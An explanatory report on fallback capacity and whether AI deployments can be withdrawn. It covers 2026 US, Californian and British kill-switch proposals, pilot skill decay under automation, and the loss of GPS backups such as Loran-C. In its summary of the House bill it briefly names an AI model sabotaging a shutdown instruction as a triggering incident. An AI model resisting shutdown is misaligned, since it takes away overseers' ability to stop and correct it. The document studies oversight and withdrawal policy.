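# Loss of non-AI fallback capacity and whether AI deployments can be withdrawn

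## What it takes to withdraw an AI system

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it out of use. An operator may do this because the system proves dangerous, unlawful or unreliable, or because its supplier has failed or fallen out with a government. Someone must then do the system's work another way or leave it undone. Fallback capacity consists of the people, equipment, records, suppliers and legal authority needed to do that work without the system.

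Fallback capacity tends to shrink when nobody uses it. Much of the evidence comes from older technologies, including autopilot, satellite navigation and copper telephone lines. A smaller amount comes from AI systems that companies and governments removed between 2023 and 2026. The fallback decayed or disappeared in some of these cases and survived better than expected in others.

Withdrawability is the degree to which an operator or a government can take a system out of use without intolerable harm. It is well defined only for a given notice period and length of absence. A hospital that could manage without its AI triage software for an afternoon after a week's warning may be unable to manage for a month with no warning.

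### The 2026 kill-switch proposals

Political debate about turning AI off has mostly concerned whether anyone can make a running system stop, which is a separate question from what it takes to withdraw one. Several "kill switch" proposals came before legislators in 2026. In June of that year, Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, was suspended.

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), its supporters cited a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI models. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in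 the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended model conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A company that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

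The bill mentions a fallback in one clause. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, the last of which is moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* accurately says the government "could" require this fallback of developers, because the Secretary may consider such a rule and then leave it out. The clause is also weak because an earlier version of a model is still AI from the same company and will often share the fault that prompted the order.

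Under the bill, the company has to notify operators and users of a covered model, as far as practicable, after the order arrives, so they have no assurance of any warning. The company then has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary does not answer, the petition counts as refused. Users would therefore have to cope with the order for about a week before this first appeal ended. The bill gives the right to petition only to the company, not to a bank or hospital that runs on the model.

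Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the developer, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He was objecting to the burden of installing switches, but a clinic that turns off its prescription software also needs someone who can still check prescriptions. Kennedy did not mention a duty to keep such a person when he described his bill.

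In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down fully and promptly. His executive order of 18 September 2026 returned to the idea by giving officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The recommendations would make companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to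 act, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. A demonstration would be better evidence than a written assurance, but it would show only that the model stops. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' longer list includes a test of whether the model's users can carry on without it.

The British debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment that would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and, where national security is at stake, data centres. An earlier Commons amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would require data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, maintaining secure channels to the Secretary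 of State and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before resuming operations.

Those exercises would show that an operator can receive a shutdown direction safely and carry it out. Sobel's clause does not provide for an exercise in which, for example, a water company spends a day without the AI system. Yet the clause expressly covers systems used by providers of essential services, and it includes large-scale disruption of those services among the catastrophes that justify a shutdown. If the services depended on the system, shutting it down could cause such disruption.

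A critic's main objection to the Clement-Jones proposal in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* is that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A domestic supplier would protect them against a decision taken in Washington or Beijing, but it would do little for a firm whose staff can no longer do the work without AI.

According to these accounts, none of the proposals requires anyone to keep a fallback, though the House bill comes closest. The omission is defensible, because the developer can shut a model down but thousands of separate users would have to maintain the fallbacks, and a law aimed at a handful of AI companies is poorly suited to making a hospital train its clerks to work without AI. A shutdown may also be right whatever the disruption, if the system is dangerous enough. But in all but the most extreme emergencies,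 an official who expects hospitals and payment systems to fail when a model stops has a strong reason to hesitate, so the lack of a fallback weakens the power to shut it down.

### The five parts of fallback capacity

Imagine a public housing benefit office where caseworkers used to check each application against payslips and tenancy agreements, then decide it. An AI system now does this for ordinary claims and passes unusual ones to a human. After five years, the office wants to know whether it could go back to having caseworkers handle every claim.

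The obvious worry is whether the staff can still do the work. Some caseworkers have retired and the office has not replaced them. Those who remain handle only the unusual claims, so they may be very good at disputed tenancies but slow at the plain cases that make up most of the work. Skill decay, the decline of a skill through lack of practice, can make a team less capable even if its headcount has not changed. New recruits never learned the skill, because caseworkers used to learn it by handling plain cases.

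An office can keep its staff but lose the equipment they need. The office let the licence for the caseworkers' older case-management program lapse to save money, and it auctioned its scanners. Without a program in which to open claims or a way to issue payments, twenty experienced people will clear few claims.

Gaps in the records are easier to overlook, because the office holds more data than it ever did. The AI system stores extracted figures and a score, but not the kind of note a caseworker would have written to explain why a lodger's rent did not count as income. The guidance manual is also out of date, because for five years the office has entered each rule change directly into the system's settings. Some of what the manual left out was tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and never fully write down.

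Suppliers disappear for reasons unrelated to the office. The agency that used to send trained temporary staff every January closed that part of its business because its other clients had automated too. The same may have happened to the company that maintained the old program.

Withdrawal also requires the legal authority to decide claims without the AI system. Suppose parliament amended the regulations so that only the approved digital system may issue a decision, or set a two-day deadline for every claim, which no human team can meet. The office could then be unable to decide a claim lawfully even if its staff, software and files were in perfect order. Legal authority is the only one of the five parts that money cannot restore, although a legislature acting urgently can sometimes restore it faster than anyone can train a caseworker.

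### Notice, replacement and scale

The office's fallback needs depend on whether the withdrawal is sudden or phased. A sudden withdrawal, such as one forced by an emergency shutdown order, comes without notice. A phased withdrawal gives the office a transition period to retrain people and reissue the manual while the AI system keeps deciding claims. The transition helps only if the office uses it, which takes spare staff, but the system has made spare staff look wasteful.

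What replaces an AI system matters as much as how much notice the office gets. In a vendor switch, the office replaces one supplier's AI system with another's. This takes a contract, some integration work and a period of testing, but hardly any caseworkers. In a full withdrawal, the work returns to people or to non-AI tools, and the office needs all five parts of the fallback. People often confuse the two in public discussion, but a successful vendor switch is good evidence only that the office does not depend on one company, and very weak evidence that it could do without AI.

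Whether an AI system can be withdrawn also depends on how many organisations lose it at once. A single benefits office can borrow caseworkers from the next town. If every benefits office in the country loses the same system at once, none has staff to lend, so the sector cannot cope in the way that one office could. A state faces this problem in several sectors together, with tax offices, insurers and hospitals all looking for the same experienced clerks, but unlike a firm, it can change the law or postpone a deadline. The kill-switch proposals raise the problem at this larger scale, because a model that earns its developer $500 million a year has a great many users, and an order to shut it down would affect all of them at about the same time.

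### Restoration time and tolerable outage

These cases can be compared by their restoration time and tolerable outage. Restoration time is how long it takes to bring the fallback up to an acceptable level of service. Tolerable outage is how long the service can be interrupted before the harm becomes unacceptable. Financial regulators set a similar limit, which they call an impact tolerance.

Suppose the benefits office would need two weeks to replace its equipment, six weeks to find suppliers, two months to put its records and manual in order, four months to train people and five months to get the regulations changed. If all the work could be done at the same time, the restoration time would be five months, the length of the longest task. But trainers cannot teach from a manual that is five years out of date, so training has to wait for the records and manual. Those two steps take six months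 together, which makes the restoration time six months. Spending on the quickest parts would not shorten it, and a single neglected part can delay the whole restoration.

Write *R* for the restoration time, *N* for the notice period, *L* for the length of the absence and *T* for the tolerable outage. If restoration starts on the day of the notice, the service is down for *R* − *N*, or for *L* if the AI system comes back sooner. (If the notice is longer than the restoration time, there is no interruption.) The withdrawal is tolerable when

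min(*L*, max(0, *R* − *N*)) ≤ *T*.

Whether the office can cope with losing its AI system depends on how long the system is gone, how much notice the office gets, and whether another system can replace it. If claimants can go three weeks without decisions before evictions begin, the office can tolerate a three-day failure even with no fallback. A permanent, full withdrawal without notice would interrupt decisions for six months, far over the limit, but the same withdrawal with six months' notice would cause no interruption. The office could also survive the sudden loss of its present supplier if it could bring in another company's system within two weeks.

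Both quantities in the inequality are imprecise. Restoration time is usually a guess until somebody tries to restore something. It also depends on what counts as acceptable service. An office that decided only the claims of people facing eviction could be ready much sooner. Tolerable outage is partly a judgement about whose harm counts, since a claimant with savings can wait longer than one without. A restoration time longer than the tolerable outage does not prove that withdrawal is impossible, and further tests are needed to reach that conclusion.

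### The Collingridge dilemma

The benefits office could easily have kept its old program and a few practised caseworkers in the first year, but it had little reason to because the system had not yet gone wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the general form of this problem the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can still change a technology cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of economic and social life, and changing it is expensive and slow.

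Collingridge attributed the second stage to entrenchment, in which other technologies and the organisations around them adjust to the new technology until changing it means changing all of them. He doubted that anyone could forecast social effects well enough to prevent this, so he advised decision-makers to favour technologies that remain easy to correct and to keep their options open in case they choose wrongly. A kill switch only partly follows this advice, because it preserves the technical ability to stop a system, but stopping it still becomes more disruptive over time.

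Lost fallback may be a warning sign that a technology has entered the second stage, because it is a form of entrenchment that observers can see early. For example, anyone with access to a claims office can find out now how many of its staff have decided an ordinary claim in the past year and whether the old program still runs, even though nobody can yet say what harm the new system will have done in ten years.

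The loss of a fallback is an imperfect sign that a technology has become hard to withdraw. Societies often give up old methods without regret, and a lost fallback may be quick to rebuild or may serve a task that people can leave undone for months. A technology can also become hard to remove while its fallback still works, because its owners lobby for it or its users have grown fond of it. Lost fallback is most informative when restoring it would take longer than people can go without the service. For a skill, the restoration time depends on how fast people lose it and how fast they can regain it.

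## Airline pilots and the decay of manual flying skill

Researchers can measure skill decay unusually well in airline pilots. The autopilot does most of the flying on a modern airliner, with the pilots as its fallback, and simulators record how accurately pilots fly without it. An autopilot is far simpler than a modern AI system, but it leaves the people who may have to take over short of practice in much the same way.

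Pilots also rely on other automatic equipment. The flight director is a display that shows which control movements to make, the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed, and the flight management computer guides the aircraft along a route the crew has entered. A pilot who flies on "raw data" turns off the autopilot and the flight director and works from the basic instruments.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

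Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation erodes skills that operators may later need. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants but took some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated process gives an operator little practice at controlling it. An experienced operator who adjusts a process by hand makes few movements, and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The expert may also be unable to tell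 whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators usually take over from the machine when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. They also start with a poor understanding of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time to do this when a failure is sudden.

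Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade too, because people recall best what they use often. She said this kind of knowledge develops only through practice with feedback, so classroom teaching cannot replace that practice. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand and still drew on that experience, but she warned that later generations would not have it.

She recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she advised that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in.

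Bainbridge also distinguished processes that an operator can shut down from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. When an autopilot disconnects in mid-air, the pilot gets no notice and may have only seconds to take over, so the pilot must already have the skill. An airline that decided to stop using autopilots could retrain its pilots first. The simulator studies mostly test readiness for sudden failure and provide only indirect evidence of how long retraining would take.

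### Fine control of the aircraft

Matthew Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). Each flew a simulated instrument approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to abandon the landing because of cloud. An examiner rated the performance of 78% of the pilots as desirable and that of the other 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check.

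Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots flew. Past experience on less automated aircraft was associated with somewhat smoother control movements, but not with more accurate flying. Recent practice mattered more. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach, with a correlation of −0.44 between the number of manual approaches and variation in airspeed. Airspeed is important because an aircraft that loses too much of it can stall.

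Ebbatson used about seventy measures, so roughly four would have passed his 5% significance test by chance. Twelve passed, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Cause and effect are harder to separate, because confident pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, in which case skill would lead to practice as well as practice to skill.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reduced this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by comparing pilots whose jobs gave them different amounts of practice. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. The short-haul pilots had made about sixteen landings each in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots about three. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown.

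The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than the short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or years since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), which reanalysed the same flights, reports that the long-haul captains had far more experience, averaging almost 15,000 flying hours compared with about 3,400 for the short-haul first officers. It also found that 78% of short-haul pilots mostly kept correcting small errors on the vertical path, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots, who more often let a steady error persist.

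The two groups flew different aircraft, which weakens the comparison. Short-haul pilots used an Airbus A320 simulator, and long-haul pilots used a simulator of the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and pilots of both must meet the same limits, but the aircraft could still account for part of the difference between the groups.

Average differences do not show how many pilots fell below an acceptable standard. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 pilots with the legal limits for a licence test. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains and two of the 30 short-haul first officers went outside those limits. In recent simulator sessions, the captains had concentrated on executive decisions and the first officers on manual flying, so the gap may partly reflect training. These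 pilots probably overlap with the 126 pilots, so the two results should not count as independent evidence.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 American airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline transport licence. Haslbeck and colleagues add that the pilots in Gillen's research had overrated their own skills. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots believed that automation had weakened their skills, but pilots who notice a decline may still underestimate it.

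### Keeping track of position and diagnosing faults

Flying by hand also takes thought. A pilot has to know where the aircraft is and what comes next on the chart, and has to notice when an instrument is wrong. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found in 1971 that these mental skills fade faster than physical ones. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position.

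Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar split among working pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they even sometimes practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. Even so, with both off, the pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude most of the time during the arrival, and their performance did not differ significantly from when the autopilot was on.

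This result and the European results can both be true because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an altitude, while the European teams recorded small deviations continuously. A pilot can become less precise without making an error that Casner's team would have counted. The team also tested only 16 pilots, so it could have missed a moderate decline.

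The pilots had much more trouble without the flight management computer. They had to navigate by VOR, a network of ground radio beacons that airliners relied on before satellite navigation, and none had practised this recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment to a beacon. But four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. The more serious errors came from losing track of the flight's progress, not from forgetting how to work the equipment.

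The team then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked on a problem, but five of the 16 did not compare that altimeter with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the air-pressure sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen pilots slowed until the stall warning activated. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power, and half the group triggered the warning at least four times.

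Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings in the airspeed test. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they let their attention drift. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people cannot rule out that weaker pilots simply have more trouble concentrating. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from present performance and the pilots' reports of their training. The simulator was harsher than a real cockpit in one respect, because the researchers told the co-pilot not to point out mistakes.

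### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Haslbeck and colleagues cite two well-known accidents as signs of poor manual flying skill. The official investigators gave a more complicated account of both.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, explained in its presentation of the *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. The crew's control movements then destabilised the aircraft, and nobody connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. According to the summary in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the co-pilots never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

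According to FlightGlobal, the BEA attributed the excessive control movements to startle and shock, made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. An earlier BEA report had found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so the accident is better evidence of a training gap than of the decay of a learned skill.

The aircraft's design also contributed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and that work to replace them had begun two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had considered the icing problem and decided not to require the change. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it.

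Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2014 report that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to watch their airspeed, and that the pilot had unintentionally stopped the autothrottle from controlling it. The board's list of contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, shortcomings in how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it, fatigue, and inadequate training in visual approaches. The board also judged that more manual flying in 777 training would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power.

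Lost or undeveloped handling skill therefore played a larger role in Asiana 214 than in Air France 447, but the pilot's misunderstanding of the automation was just as important. Operators who have to take back part of a task need to know exactly which parts the automation still controls. Casner's pilots had a similar difficulty with partial automation. When they abandoned a landing, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases while steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only 2 of 32 on raw data.

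### Mandated practice

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to concerns about manual flying with a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it adopted a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to provide simulator training in recovering from a stall, flying slowly by hand, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The loss of reliable airspeed readings began the Air France accident and gave most of Casner's pilots trouble.

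Checking whether pilots get enough practice has been harder. In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not ensured that airlines' training gave manual flying enough attention. The FAA published fuller guidance covering manual flying in November 2022, but airlines do not have to follow it. Even an airline that records every simulator session may know little about how much its pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights.

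Practice on passenger flights also carries a risk. Pilots told Ebbatson they faced a "catch 22", because turning off the automation raised their workload and the chance of straying outside the limits, while leaving it on let their skills fade. The pilots in his simulator study had averaged 25 flights in the previous month but only three manual approaches. Simulator practice avoids the danger to passengers but costs money and takes pilots away from their routes. *Flying the Needles* suggests rotating long-haul pilots through short-haul work, which would give them more landings without extra simulator time.

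The kind of practice matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the simulated faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. If so, it had the weakness Bainbridge warned of in 1983, when she advised teaching general strategies for unforeseen faults.

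### How quickly pilots could regain the skill

Ebbatson and the Haslbeck teams compared different pilots at one point in time. None of them retrained the weaker pilots and timed their recovery, so Ebbatson's finding about the previous month does not show that a few weeks of practice would restore a rusty pilot. It is still reasonable to expect handling skill to recover within weeks, because these pilots had learned it thoroughly and most still flew within the legal limits. There is less reason to expect the same of navigation and fault diagnosis.

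The rest of the fallback is in good condition. Airliners still have manual controls, the charts and procedures exist, and pilots remain licensed to fly by hand. Airlines also have simulators and examiners to identify pilots who need help. Regulators require much of this and airlines pay for it, so it survives even though pilots rarely need it. An office that has replaced its clerks with software usually has no regulator requiring it to keep the clerks' skills current.

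Simulator time could still limit how fast a whole industry recovered. Ebbatson could not add half an hour to every training session because several airlines shared the same heavily booked simulator. If all airlines had to retrain their pilots at once, the airlines would compete for the same simulators and instructors.

The longer-term threat is to initial training. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring results on handling apply to pilots who first mastered the skill, and may not hold if flight schools teach it less. Haslbeck and colleagues observed that the industry was cutting the required hours of manual training with each new aircraft type. Pilots who never learned to fly well by hand would need full instruction, which takes much longer than a refresher course.

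## GPS and the closure of its backup systems

The radio beacons that gave Casner's pilots trouble belong to an older navigation network that satellites have largely replaced. The best-known satellite system is the Global Positioning System (GPS), which has about thirty satellites. The US military operates it, and anyone can use it for free. Russia, China and the European Union run similar systems, and specialists call all of them global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). As people came to rely on GPS, governments closed some of the ground-based systems that could have backed it up and kept others, so industries that still have a fallback can be compared with industries that lost one.

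### Position and time

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position along with the exact time of the message. A receiver multiplies the message's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from the satellite. Light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a small error in the receiver's own clock would ruin the result. The receiver therefore treats that error as something else to solve for. If the receiver is at position *x*, satellite *i* is at *sᵢ*, and the message appears to take time *τᵢ* to arrive, then

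|*x* − *sᵢ*| = *c*(*τᵢ* − *b*),

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. Its position is usually accurate to about 8 metres, according to O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, and it also learns the time to within about ten billionths of a second.

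Many GPS users need only the time. Mobile phone masts can pass a moving caller from one to the next only if their clocks match precisely. Electricity companies use GPS time to line up measurements from distant parts of the grid and work out how a fault spread. Stock exchanges use it to timestamp trades, which lets regulators see who traded first.

The consultancy London Economics reported in *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017) that most people in Britain would describe GPS only as a way to find out where they are. Businesses can also overlook that GPS supplies the time. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, report that many critical sectors depend on satellite signals without knowing it. A company that buys a phone service has no particular reason to ask where the network gets its time, and the signal has almost always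 been available. Flytkjær and Sabri also cite a 2011 warning from the Royal Academy of Engineering that users often had no backup to satellites, or had one that they neither maintained nor practised with.

Equipment that loses the GPS signal can keep time on its own clock, which engineers call holdover. Holdover lasts a few hours on the cheapest devices and more than a month on the best atomic clocks. The service keeps running during that time while its operator looks for another source of time. Drivers and ships' crews who use GPS to navigate have no such interval and lose their position at once.

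### The shutdown of Loran-C

The main American alternative to GPS was Loran-C, a network of ground stations that sent out powerful low-frequency radio pulses. A receiver worked out its position by comparing when pulses from different stations arrived. Loran-C was accurate to between 18 and 90 metres, while GPS with a correction service is accurate to between 2 and 4 metres. Loran-C's timing was accurate to about 100 nanoseconds, which is ample for most timing users. Engineers also developed an improved version, eLoran, with a position error of 8 to 20 metres.

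The US Coast Guard ran 24 Loran stations. It said it was closing them because few people used Loran and neither the armed forces nor the transport sector still needed it, according to MarineLink's *Photo Release*. The Obama administration had also promised to end unnecessary federal programmes. Ocean Navigator, a magazine for mariners, put the expected savings at $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years.

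In October 2009, Congress set two conditions for closing Loran-C, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a page on the US government's GPS website. The head of the Coast Guard had to certify that the closure would not harm maritime safety, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need the Loran infrastructure as a backup for GPS. Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* reported that Homeland Security made its certification before the government had decided whether GPS needed any backup. The U.S. Coast Guard argued in *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) that the government could finish studying the question without keeping Loran-C on the air.

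That was true of the study, but closing the network made eLoran, one possible answer, much more expensive. The government had already spent $160 million over ten years modernising part of the network, which could have become the basis for eLoran. Running Loran for another few years would have kept that option open at a cost of about $38 million a year, judging by the claimed savings.

Most American Loran-C transmitters stopped broadcasting on 8 February 2010. Five stations stayed on for some months because agreements with Canada or Russia covered them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Termination of the Loran-C Signal* advised remaining users to move to GPS by the shutdown date, so the official transition plan increased dependence on GPS, which Loran could have backed up. In April 2010, demolition crews blew up the 1,350-foot Loran tower at Port Clarence, Alaska.

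Congress later restricted further dismantling of the Loran sites. In 2018 it passed the National Timing Resilience and Security Act, which gave the Secretary of Transportation two years to establish a land-based timing system that could take over from GPS. The duty depended on funding, and Congress did not provide the money to build the system. The Department of Transportation tested backup technologies from eleven companies in 2020, but the two-year deadline passed without a national backup in operation.

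### Radio beacons and celestial navigation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, decided in 2016 to keep part of its ground network as a deliberate fallback, cutting the number of VOR beacons from 896 to about 590. It chose the remaining sites so that an aircraft that loses GPS over the contiguous United States should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without satellites. The smaller network could not carry normal traffic efficiently, but it lets aircraft land safely and costs much less than the full network.

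Interference disrupted GPS around Denver in January 2022 and around Dallas–Fort Worth that October, testing aviation's backups. Delays, diversions and cancellations at both airports stayed close to the annual average and did not differ significantly from the week before, according to London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024). Both disruptions were short and local, and aircraft could use GPS again once they left the area. A national outage would demand more of crews, and the mistakes made by the pilots in Casner's study suggest that the FAA has preserved backup equipment better than pilots' skills.

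In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It brought back basic lessons in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The Navy could do this fairly easily because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. International licensing rules still required merchant officers to learn celestial navigation, so other academies had never stopped teaching it, and governments still published the astronomical tables that navigators need. But a sextant needs a clear sky and typically gives a position only to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel. It also cannot replace GPS in synchronising phone networks.

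### The American outage estimate

The usual estimate that losing GPS would cost $1 billion a day comes from a study of the benefits of GPS that O'Connor and colleagues at RTI International did for NIST, the US standards institute. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*, the office and a government committee on satellite navigation asked RTI to add the outage analysis. The Department of Commerce set the length of the outage at 30 days, although the researchers did not know whether a solar storm or an attack could disable GPS for that long.

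The researchers assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese systems would fail too, and that nobody could bring Loran back within the 30 days. Each industry would have to rely on the clocks it already owned or return to the methods it used before GPS. They drew on nearly 200 experts and estimated that the US private sector would lose $30.3 billion, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. An outage during spring planting would add about $15 billion, because many large farms use tractors that steer by GPS. The total leaves out aviation and railways.

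The figure for mobile networks, $9.8 billion, makes up about a third of the total and rests on little evidence. Seven experts described how they thought service would deteriorate. The researchers turned each description into a curve and averaged the curves to get *fₜ*, the fraction of normal service left on day *t*. They then valued the lost service at the industry's daily revenue of about $552 million:

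loss = Σ (1 − *fₜ*) × $552 million, summed over the 30 days.

One expert expected the networks to fail completely after about two weeks, while several others thought some service, probably calls and texts, would last the month. No current employee of a network operator agreed to an interview. The range for this sector alone is $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion.

The loss also grows as clocks drift, from $37 million on the first day to $431 million on the thirtieth, so the average of $1 billion a day for the whole economy is a poor guide to the cost of a short outage.

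Other users of GPS timing would lose much less. Financial firms would lose almost nothing, because their backup clocks can easily stay within 50 milliseconds of official time for a month, which is the accuracy American rules require. The electricity industry would lose $275 million. In 2019 it used GPS time mostly to analyse past faults, not to control the grid. But experts expected grid control to start using it within five to ten years, so the estimate may already be too low.

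Shipping is the clearest example of what losing a fallback can do. The researchers also calculated how much GPS had benefited each industry since 1984, compared with what would have happened if the older systems had stayed in service. For maritime industries the benefit was negligible, because Loran and the crews' own skills would have met their needs. Yet with Loran gone, the same industries would lose $10.4 billion in a 30-day GPS outage, more than any other sector unless the outage fell in the planting season. Loran would probably not have prevented all of that loss, since ports have automated since then and a position error of 18 metres is too large to guide a crane to a container.

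### The British outage estimates

London Economics estimated in 2017 that a five-day loss of satellite navigation would cost Britain £5.2 billion. Flytkjær and Sabri, of the same consultancy, updated the estimate in 2021, and the government published the update in 2023. They estimated that a one-day outage would cost £1.4 billion and that a seven-day outage, which a Cabinet Office group had chosen as a reasonable worst case, would cost £7.6 billion.

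Emergency services account for £3.5 billion of the seven-day figure. Call handlers would take longer to locate callers, and dispatchers would lose track of their vehicles, so services would need more staff and patients would wait longer. Road users would lose £1.7 billion, including drivers who do not use satellite navigation but would get stuck behind those who do. Ports would lose £1.3 billion because their automated cranes would stop and have no alternative. Aviation would lose only £4 million.

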